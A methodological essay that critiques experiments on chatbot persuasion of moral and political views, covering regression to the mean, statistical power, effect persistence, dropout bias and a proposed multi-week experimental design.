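Moral judgments can change within days even when nobody tries to persuade anyone. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judged them again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66 overall and between 0.55 and 0.74 for the individual dilemmas. People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The changed ratings moved by 1.93 points on average. Counting unchanged ratings as zero, the average movement was about 0.95 points,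 equivalent to 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the overall average, but they no longer cancel out if researchers first sort the ratings into high and low groups.

In the Hong Kong experiment, first ratings averaged about 6.06. The table below shows the expected drift if r was 0.66 over two weeks, as in the study of dilemmas, and 0.9 over five minutes, which is a guess.

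| Shift | Assumed r | Expected drift | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, immediately | 0.9 | +0.29 | +1.25 |
| Up, two weeks later | 0.66 | +0.98 | +1.48 |
| Down, immediately | 0.9 | −0.14 | −0.50 |
| Down, two weeks later | 0.66 | −0.48 | −0.67 |

On these assumptions, regression to the mean would account for about a quarter of the immediate changes and about two-thirds of the changes at follow-up. The dilemmas differ from the Hong Kong events, so the true shares could be quite different. The formula also assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, and it can be inaccurate when they don't. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, applied it to 34 untreated people with low physical health scores. The formula predicted that their scores would rise by 3.4 points over three months, but they rose by 8.3.

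### The comparison group and the matched check

A comparison group removes regression to the mean only if its first ratings are as extreme as those of the persuaded group. Linden recommends random assignment because it exposes both groups to the same drift. The Hong Kong comparison lacks this match because it averages the unrelated chats across high and low first ratings. Upward and downward drift cancel out in that average, so it stays flat even when individual ratings move. The persuasive rounds were sorted by first rating, so their averages still include the drift.

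The study's overall "persuasion index" has the same problem. It divides each change by the first rating. In the persuasive rounds, a change counts as positive if it goes in the direction the chatbot argued for, which is nearly always towards the middle. In the unrelated rounds, a change counts as positive only if the rating goes up. Suppose one rating drifts from 3 to 4 and another from 8 to 7, with no persuasion. These changes score +0.33 and +0.13 in the persuasive rounds, averaging 0.23, but +0.33 and −0.13 in the unrelated rounds, averaging 0.10. The index would show a persuasive effect even though ratings changed in the same way in both kinds of round.

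Teng and colleagues recognised the risk and ran a better check in their supplement. They split the unrelated rounds by first rating, then compared the high ratings with those the chatbot had tried to lower and the low ratings with those it had tried to raise. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings targeted for persuasion had changed significantly. The difference between targeted and untargeted ratings was clear for upward persuasion (p = 0.008) and borderline for downward persuasion (p = 0.045). This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study. Ratings seem to have drifted little over five minutes, and the persuasive conversations had an effect that a chat about pets didn't.

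By the follow-up, however, the high ratings in the unrelated rounds had fallen (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts, while the persuaded ratings had stayed roughly where they were. The gap between them had therefore narrowed, which means that part of the change the chatbot produced in five minutes would have happened within two weeks anyway. Teng and colleagues instead conclude from this pattern that the persuasion lasted "independent of regression artifacts". Measuring the remaining effect would require comparing the change from first rating to follow-up in the two sets of matched ratings, and the article does not report that comparison.

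The comparison with an unrelated chat also does not remove any effect of thinking about the event for five minutes, which could soften a snap judgment. In this design, regression to the mean, second thoughts and persuasion all pull ratings towards the middle. Randomly choosing which direction the chatbot argued for each event would have separated persuasion from the other two. Half of the people who marked 3 would then have faced a chatbot arguing for 1, and the difference between the halves would have excluded anything that affects both equally. A low first rating leaves little room to move further down, so this test would work best with first ratings near the middle of the scale.

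### Two further claims

Teng and colleagues write that the effects "in terms of effect size, even strengthened" over two weeks. Ratings immediately after the talks and at the follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction. The claim relies on the printed d, which rose from 1.576 to 2.269. If these numbers are actually standard deviations, the rise means only that the changes in people's ratings varied more at the follow-up. Effect sizes calculated with the SD of the changes fell from 0.79 to 0.65 for the upward effect and were stable for the downward one. Average ratings did move slightly further from the first ratings, by 0.23 and 0.17 points, but the drift in the unrelated rounds could explain that.

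The second claim is that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, since they liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it. The study reports no question about whether the chatbot had tried to change participants' minds. When Velez and colleagues asked this about their basic-income conversations, participants rated the persuasive chatbot far higher on trying to change their minds. The Hong Kong chatbot's instructions were subtler, so its participants may have missed what it was doing, but this is a guess.

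The experimenter could not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and told participants so. This counts in the study's favour because it should have reduced any wish to impress the experimenter.

### Statistical power and exaggerated effects

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if there is a true effect of a given size. Low power makes it easy to miss a real effect. It also means that the significant results a small study does produce usually overestimate the size of the effect.

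Suppose that a study of euthanasia has 25 people in a persuasion group and 25 in a comparison group, and that the true effect is 0.2 SD. With ratings that have an SD of 25, this is 5 pp. The measured effect will vary from sample to sample with a standard error of √(2 ÷ 25), or about 0.28 SD. To be significant at the usual 5% level, it has to be about two standard errors from zero:

smallest significant effect = 2.01 × 0.28 ≈ 0.57 SD

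If the true effect is 5 percentage points but a study needs an estimate of at least 14 to reach significance, it can report a significant effect only by overestimating the truth by at least 2.8 times. An exactly correct estimate would be non-significant. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends that researchers publish this threshold, which they can calculate from the sample size and type of test.

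Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, calculate the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The table gives approximate values for a true effect of 0.2 SD.

| People per group | Smallest significant effect | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 SD | 11% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.28 SD | 29% | 1.8 |
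| 400 | 0.14 SD | 81% | 1.1 |

With 25 people per group, about nine in ten such studies would find no significant effect. The rest would report an effect of about 0.7 SD on average, and a few of them would get the direction wrong. If journals and news outlets favour significant results, readers will mostly hear about the exaggerated effects.

A sample of thousands of people can still be too small for its purpose. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 Americans in which the first child was a girl for 56% of the most attractive parents and 48% of the other parents. Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by no more than about two percentage points, and they expect any effect of the parents' looks to be well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from this survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance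 of being in the wrong direction.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. Calculating it requires a guess about the true effect, which is what the study is meant to estimate. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the critical effect size, or an estimate corrected for bias, is more useful. Lakens (2025) makes the same case in a blog post, *Type S and M Errors as a "Rhetorical Tool"*. Gelman replies there that the ratio helps explain what happens when people select results by significance, and that researchers should use such calculations to plan every study. Both sides accept that this selection inflates effects. For a reader of persuasion studies, the critical effect size is easier to start with because it requires no guess about the true effect.

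The Hong Kong experiment had more power than this example suggests, because each person served as their own comparison. But with 26 people and changes this varied, an upward shift had to reach about 10 pp to be significant after correcting for three comparisons. The researchers chose their sample size by assuming a large effect. Gelman and Carlin warn against such optimistic assumptions, because a study planned around a large effect is likely to miss smaller ones.

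Studies in neighbouring fields often exaggerate effects. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated 274 positive findings from 164 papers, usually with samples large enough to almost guarantee detecting an effect of the original size. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which is equivalent to a drop from about 0.5 SD to 0.2 SD in a comparison of two equal groups. Some decline was inevitable because the project repeated only positive results. *Evaluation of replication success*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that the evidence mostly favoured zero or small effects in every field except economics. These results do not show that any particular chatbot study is wrong, but they make 0.2 SD a more sensible starting guess than 1.6 SD.

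### How many people a comparison needs

For a study with two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people required is

people per group = 15.7 × (SD ÷ difference to detect)²

The SD here is the spread that remains after using each person's first rating to predict the second. If ratings have an SD of 25 and first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the remaining SD is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. Detecting a persuasive effect of 4 pp then requires 15.7 × (15 ÷ 4)², or about 220 people per group. That number rises to about 350 if the correlation is 0.66, as in the study of dilemmas a week apart, and to about 610 if there is no first rating.

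Differences between two ways of persuading people are usually smaller than the effect of persuasion itself, so they are much harder to detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants. The table applies the formula, with an SD of 15, to differences that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their political experiments.

| Comparison | Difference | People per group |
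|---|---|---|
| AI with and without limits on length and speed | 4.2 pp | 200 |
| Information prompt and plain instruction | 2.3 pp | 670 |
| Any two designs that differ by 1 pp | 1 pp | 3,500 |
| With and without personalisation | 0.43 pp | 19,000 |

These numbers apply when one experiment randomly assigns people to both designs. If two separate studies each have their own persuasion group and comparison group, the difference between their effects combines the errors of four averages. Detecting a difference of 1 pp would take about 7,000 people in each of the four groups, or 28,000 in total. No experiment on an ethical question is close to that size. When two small studies of persuasion about euthanasia report effects a few points apart, the difference may have nothing to do with their prompts or personas.

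A within-subjects design can considerably reduce the number of participants a study needs, and so can averaging answers to several questions on the same topic. Replacing people with simulated participants does not help, because simulated participants do not provide independent human opinions.

Small studies can still detect large effects. If a chatbot really moved people's ratings by 20 pp, the formula would give a sample size of only nine people per group. The formula is too rough for groups that small, but about a dozen people per group would usually be enough. A well-run small study is also a reasonable way to test a new procedure, but it is poorly suited to estimating the size of an effect or ranking designs.

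### Few scenarios

Researchers sample questions as well as people. Teng and colleagues used tests that average each person's ratings across events, so their p values can support conclusions about other people discussing the same events, but not about other events.

Suppose a chatbot's true effect averages 10 percentage points (pp) across all everyday moral questions, with a standard deviation of 6 pp between questions. A study that draws eight questions at random would have a standard error of 6 ÷ √8, or about 2.1 pp, from the choice of questions alone. Its result could easily be 6 or 14 pp, even with a million participants. With 707 questions, the number of political issues in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this error would be about 0.2 pp. The study of concern for digital minds compared only two beings, so a difference between them could reflect almost anything about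 those two.

The eight Hong Kong events were also not chosen at random. Teng and colleagues began with 100 descriptions from a standard set, removed 20 that were ambiguous in the local culture and tested the other 80. They kept the eight whose ratings for immorality and confidence were closest to the average, which gave the chatbot room to push in either direction. It also meant that people were not very sure of their judgments, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale. The events include a man telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful and a player who passes the ball only to his close friends. Few people have argued about such things before, or belong to a church or party with a position on them, so Ruth's view of euthanasia might be much harder to move.

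Uncertainty also makes answers less stable, which increases regression to the mean. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Their answers were most stable when almost every consideration favoured the same patient and less stable when considerations conflicted. Contested ethical questions resemble the choices with conflicting considerations, so studies of them need good comparison groups even more than studies of easy cases do.

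Researchers can check whether a result depends on a few questions by repeating the analysis with each question left out in turn. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their petition experiments and found that the chatbot's effect on the tedious money-raising task was no longer significant without the child-poverty petition. Their main analysis also allowed each petition to start from a different level of support, but it treated the chatbot's effect as the same for every petition. To generalise to new questions, an analysis has to let the effect vary between questions and include enough questions to estimate that variation.

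### Pooling small studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, which should make the overall estimate more precise and might reveal which designs work best. Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found a difference of 0.02 SD between language models and human persuaders, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The studies covered politics, health, propaganda and a quiz, and none was mainly about ethics.

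The 12 estimates varied more than chance would explain, with an estimated 76% of the variation reflecting real differences between studies (I² = 76%). Hölbling and colleagues tested whether these differences were related to the type of model, the topic, or whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None of these factors had a detectable effect on its own, but an analysis that combined all three explained 82% of the real variation.

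Hölbling and colleagues warn that their analysis may overfit the data, meaning that it fits the quirks of these particular studies, so it does not prove that design determines how persuasive AI is. The problem is serious because each of the seven studies in their table has its own combination of model type, topic and format, and no study varies any of these internally as the analysis defines them. The analysis therefore uses six adjustable numbers to fit seven combinations. It could closely match most of the studies' averages even if they differed for other reasons, such as the wording of the questions or the skill of the human persuaders. Nearly all the remaining variation is between pairs of estimates from the same study, which are likely to be similar anyway.

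The individual estimates also change depending on whether the factors are analysed separately or together. Using a single message instead of a conversation lowered the models' performance relative to humans by 0.05 SD in the separate analysis and by 0.49 SD in the combined one. GPT-3 models did worse than GPT-4 models in the separate analysis (by 0.06 SD) but better in the combined one (by 0.22 SD). All the studies with GPT-3 used single messages and all those with Claude used conversations, so only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and it does so in just two studies, one about politics and one about health. The large advantage for conversation comes mainly from comparing those two studies, after an adjustment for topic that relies on the studies with GPT-3.

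There was also some sign that small studies had skewed the results. One standard test for this was significant (p = 0.018), but another method found no missing studies to fill in. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low, but neither method is very informative with only 12 estimates. They attribute the asymmetry mostly to one small study with an unusually large effect, in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents. That effect could reflect a real benefit of personalisation or the exaggeration that small samples can produce. The 2025 political experiments favour the second explanation, since they found that personalisation had a benefit of less than half a percentage point.

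## What a single session can and cannot show

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions minutes after one session, and a larger sample does not change that. Ruth's rating rose from 40 to 52 after her conversation, but this doesn't show whether she will still lean that way in a month, or whether nine more conversations would take her to 90. She hasn't heard a doctor who opposes euthanasia answer the chatbot's arguments, and nobody has asked her about related questions, such as whether a patient may refuse food and water. A claim that chatbots change people's moral views usually implies that the change lasts, builds with repeated conversations, survives opposing arguments, or carries over to other questions, and each of these needs separate evidence.

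### How much of the effect remains

A follow-up needs a comparison group as much as the first measurement does, because opinions also drift for other reasons. Say that Ruth's group averages 57 right after the conversation and the comparison group 50, and that a month later the averages are 54 and 51. Then

share remaining = (54 − 51) ÷ (57 − 50) ≈ 43%

The table gives this share for six studies. The figures for Lyu and colleagues are based on the gap between their two groups, while those for Teng and colleagues are based on changes from each person's first rating, so they include regression to the mean.

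| Study | What people rated | Interval | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | Support for transgender rights | 1 week | 99% |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth towards transgender people | 1 week | 43% |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Willingness to act | 1 week | 19% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% |
| Teng and colleagues | Immoral events | 2 weeks | Over 100% |
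| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Political issues | 10 months (median) | 14% |

The two moral studies seem to show more durable change than the political ones, but their shorter follow-up interval could explain much of the difference. If an effect loses a constant proportion each week, one that falls to 36% or 42% of its original size after a month would have been at 60% or 65% after two weeks (√0.36 = 0.60 and √0.42 ≈ 0.65). Lyu and colleagues found similar shares remaining, but with 124 participants their estimates are imprecise, and the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to the whole effect.

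However, an effect probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the monthly rate of loss stayed the same, less than 0.02% of an effect would survive for ten months, whereas 14% did in the expert-persuader experiments, although those used different models and issues. If the loss does slow over time, less than 60% of the political effects would have remained at two weeks, and the moral ones may really have lasted somewhat better.

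The choice of measure clearly matters, because the three results from Crabtree and colleagues come from the same people in the same week. Willingness to act had been their most robust result right after the conversation, and it faded most. Crabtree and colleagues say their effects generally shrank, but the estimated effect on support for transgender rights hardly moved, from 0.088 to 0.087 SD. It stopped being statistically significant because the sample had fallen from 2,681 people to 1,155. Researchers who asked only about rights could have reported a lasting effect, even though the effect on petitions had almost disappeared.

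A change of opinion may last longer on some topics simply because people hear less about them afterward. People who have discussed a tax or a transport policy are likely to hear about it again over the next month, often from the other side. Hardly anyone hears further arguments about runaway trolleys, or about a father who wants his son to become a pilot, so changed opinions on such cases may last. This is a guess, but if it is right, changes in views on euthanasia should fade more like changes in political views, since people do argue about euthanasia.

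Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because earlier research, which used different tasks, found that conformity to other people's opinions wears off within about three days. Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month follow-up allows a direct comparison, since 2,782 participants in the expert-persuader experiments, who had talked to either an AI or a human, rated the same issues again. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the study.

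| Persuader | Effect right after | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 percentage points doesn't mean that its influence fades more slowly than the human persuaders'. These intervals are consistent with the AI keeping 3% to 26% of its effect and the human persuaders keeping 0% to 26% of theirs.

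When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 percentage points to 1.4 (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). One possible reason is that participants' opinions faded. Another is that only the first decision came straight after a request for money.

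### Persistence and demand effects

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by careless answers or by a wish to tell researchers what they want to hear. This is reasonable, because someone who added a few points to their answer out of politeness in November has little reason to do so again the following September, in a survey with no chatbot.

An alternative explanation is that people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Recall of exact ratings seems limited even over a week, since people who judged sacrificial dilemmas twice without any persuasion changed about half of their ratings. But to appear consistent, participants only need to remember which side they ended up on. Memory is therefore a serious alternative explanation at two weeks and a much weaker one at ten months.

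The argument from persistence also applies only to the part of the effect that persists. By the ten-month follow-up, about 11 of the original 12.9 percentage points had disappeared. Those points could have been real changes of opinion that faded, or polite answers that participants stopped giving once the chatbot conversation ended. The follow-up can't distinguish the two, so it supports a genuine shift of about 2 percentage points.

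Researchers could make a follow-up more informative by hiding its connection to the first study. They could send it under another name, change the wording and layout, and put the question about euthanasia among a dozen others. Participants would then have less reason to repeat their earlier answer just to be consistent, and less idea of what the researchers hoped to find.

### Who comes back

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but people decide for themselves whether to return. Suppose a study of views on euthanasia has 100 people in each group, half with a starting score of 30 and half with 70. The conversation raises everyone's score in the persuasion group by 6 points, but a month later the effect is gone. Everyone in the comparison group returns for the follow-up. In the persuasion group, 20 of the people who started at 30 don't return because they found the chatbot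 irritating. The people who do return average 55 in the persuasion group and 50 in the comparison group, a 5-point difference caused entirely by who dropped out.

| Group | Returned, started at 30 | Returned, started at 70 | Average at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasion | 30 | 50 | 55 |

The researchers would find a gap of 5 points and conclude that five-sixths of the effect had lasted, when none of it had. Here they could correct the error by subtracting each person's first rating, since everyone's rating has returned to where it started. That correction would fail if people's reactions to the conversation affected whether they came back for the follow-up. If people the chatbot had convinced came back more often than people it had not, the lasting change would look too large even after the adjustment.

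A problem like the first one affected the study by Crabtree and colleagues. At the one-week follow-up, people who had talked to the chatbot were 3.8 points warmer towards transgender people than the comparison group, but adjusting for their warmth at the start reduced this to 1.6 points. Some of the imbalance in starting warmth already existed in the first session. Of the 1,430 people assigned to a conversation, 528 took part in the follow-up, compared with 627 of the 1,447 in the comparison group. The two groups lost people at similar rates between the surveys (58% and 56%), but the people who left may still have differed between groups. Under worst-case assumptions about who was missing, the one-week effect could be zero or negative on every measure.

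Teng and colleagues lost only six of their 53 participants and checked that those six resembled the others in age, gender and first ratings. With so few people, the check could detect only very large differences, and even a perfect match on first ratings wouldn't show that the six had responded to the chatbot as the others did.

The ten-month follow-up is stronger in this respect. About two-thirds of the participants in the three opinion studies returned, at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers accounted for selective dropout. They also calculated the immediate and later effects from the same conversations. The shares for Crabtree and colleagues in the first table instead compare the effect on everyone who finished the first session with the effect on the minority who came back.

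### Whether repeated conversations add up

How far repeated conversations can add up depends partly on how much of each one's effect survives until the next. If every conversation adds a shift of s points, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives each interval, then

shift after n conversations = s × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

The total can never exceed s ÷ (1 − r). The table uses a shift of 7 points per conversation.

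| Share surviving to the next conversation | After 1 | After 2 | After 4 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7 points | 9.8 points | 11.4 points | 11.7 points |
| 80% | 7 points | 12.6 points | 20.7 points | 35 points |

In the 2025 political experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At the same rate of decay, about 80% would remain after a week. Monthly conversations would therefore soon stop adding much to the total shift, while weekly ones could in theory make it very large. But the formula assumes that every conversation has the same effect as the first. Later ones may have less effect because the model has already used its best arguments or because people are near the end of the scale.

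Repeated sessions could be more persuasive if people come to trust the model. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every group found the chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. These findings don't show whether participants also became easier to persuade.

No published experiment seems to have repeated persuasive conversations about an ethical question over several weeks. The nearest evidence comes from other topics. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. The model tried to persuade them of the correct answer. Finally, participants judged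 new items without help.

The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But people's accuracy when judging new items on their own was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fake news.

Rani and colleagues have only weak evidence for their warning that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The researchers compared participants with their own earlier results, not with people who did the same three sessions without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. Dropout and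 failed attention checks had also reduced the sample from 105. It is safer to conclude that three sessions changed many individual verdicts without any sign of a general improvement.

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested a long series of much weaker attempts at persuasion. For four weeks, 3,160 American voters used a custom-built chatbot for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. Over the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view on basic income whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. At the end, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 SD compared with those of people who had used the unmodified chatbot. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as far. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew.

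This result does not rule out accumulation, because most participants received very little persuasion. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open attempt. However, the third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, even though they had more than twice as many persuasive conversations (1.87 against 0.78). The effect was larger among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the day before the final survey (0.099 SD) than among those who had done so in the week before (0.059 SD). Participants chose when to discuss such subjects, so this is not a clean comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if the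 effect of each mention faded before the next.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that comes closer to a series of full conversations. In it, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly ten-turn conversations with the same model about the same topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After every session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

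The ratings of opinion change cannot be added together, because someone who reports a change of 20 every week may have moved steadily in one direction or gone back and forth. The charity question is more useful because its answers show the direction of change, though they could drift over four weeks for reasons unrelated to the conversations. The dataset also covers an unusually persistent group. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and Carrillo and colleagues removed another 44 during quality checks.

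### Opposing arguments and new questions

In most persuasion experiments, participants hear one side and then give their final rating. Even in the contest between AI and human experts, each participant talked to only one persuader at a time. A large effect in such a study shows how well an argument works unopposed, but it may mean little once people hear the other side. The military cadets who followed one recommendation on a war dilemma mostly switched again when they received the opposite one.

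A long follow-up tests resistance to opposing arguments only indirectly, because participants may encounter some before it. The effect of 1.9 percentage points that remained after ten months had presumably survived some ordinary political debate. But nobody knows which opposing arguments each participant heard, and people can avoid views they dislike. Having a model argue the other side would give all participants a similar challenge.

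Evidence that persuasion carries over to new questions is also thin. Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to change only participants' ratings of immorality, but they also asked participants how severely the person in each event deserved to be punished. Their overall index showed a modest shift in punishment ratings right after the conversations (p = 0.026) but no detectable shift two weeks later (p = 0.62). When they analyzed the two directions of persuasion separately, pushing participants to be stricter raised punishment ratings only at the two-week follow-up, and pushing them to be more lenient had no detectable effect.

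Teng and colleagues point out that punishment is a separate judgment from wrongness, so one can change without the other. Ruth could come to think that a teacher who hits a student's hand with a ruler has acted less badly than she first thought, and still want the school to dismiss him. But the pattern would look much the same if participants had changed only the rating the chatbot discussed.

Lyu and colleagues tested a wider form of transfer, from dilemmas to policies, but only in the same session as the conversations. The follow-up in their other experiment used the same dilemmas that participants had already discussed. Neither experiment shows a lasting change in judgments about something new, which is what most people would mean by a change in someone's moral outlook.

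### A design that could test all four claims

Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound persuasion. One such experiment could use four weekly conversations, one each on euthanasia, selling a kidney, compulsory vaccination and recreational drugs. The persuasive model would argue each time from the principle that competent adults may decide what happens to their own bodies. A neutral model would discuss the same questions without taking a side. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups.

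| Group | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Persuasive | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| Early | Persuasive | Neutral | Neutral |
| Recent | Neutral | Neutral | Persuasive |
| None | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

A month later, a random half of each group would talk to an opposing model, which argues that society should protect people from choices they cannot undo. The final survey would come a month after that and would appear to come from a different research team. It would begin with questions that no conversation had covered, such as whether an adult may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, and end with euthanasia and the other questions that had been discussed.

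Among people who never talked with the opposing model, comparing the early group with the group that had no persuasive conversations would show whether the effect of one conversation lasts. Comparing the repeated group with the recent group would show whether the three earlier conversations added anything, since both groups had their last persuasive conversation in the same week. The answers to the new questions would show whether any effect carries over to them.

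To test whether persuasion survives opposition, researchers should look only at people who met the opposing model and compare the repeated group with the unpersuaded group. Comparing persuaded people who met the opposing model with those who did not would only measure how persuasive that model is.

The experiment would have to be large because it measures only what remains of an effect. If a conversation moves opinion by 7 pp and 40% of that remains, the researchers need to detect 2.8 pp. The new questions have no first rating to make the estimate more precise, so with an SD of 25 the earlier formula gives 15.7 × (25 ÷ 2.8)², or about 1,250 people in each half-group. With eight half-groups, 10,000 people would have to finish, so about 15,000 would have to start if a third drop out. Averaging the answers to several new questions would reduce these numbers. Even without averaging, the experiment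 would need about a fifth as many people as the political experiments of 2025.
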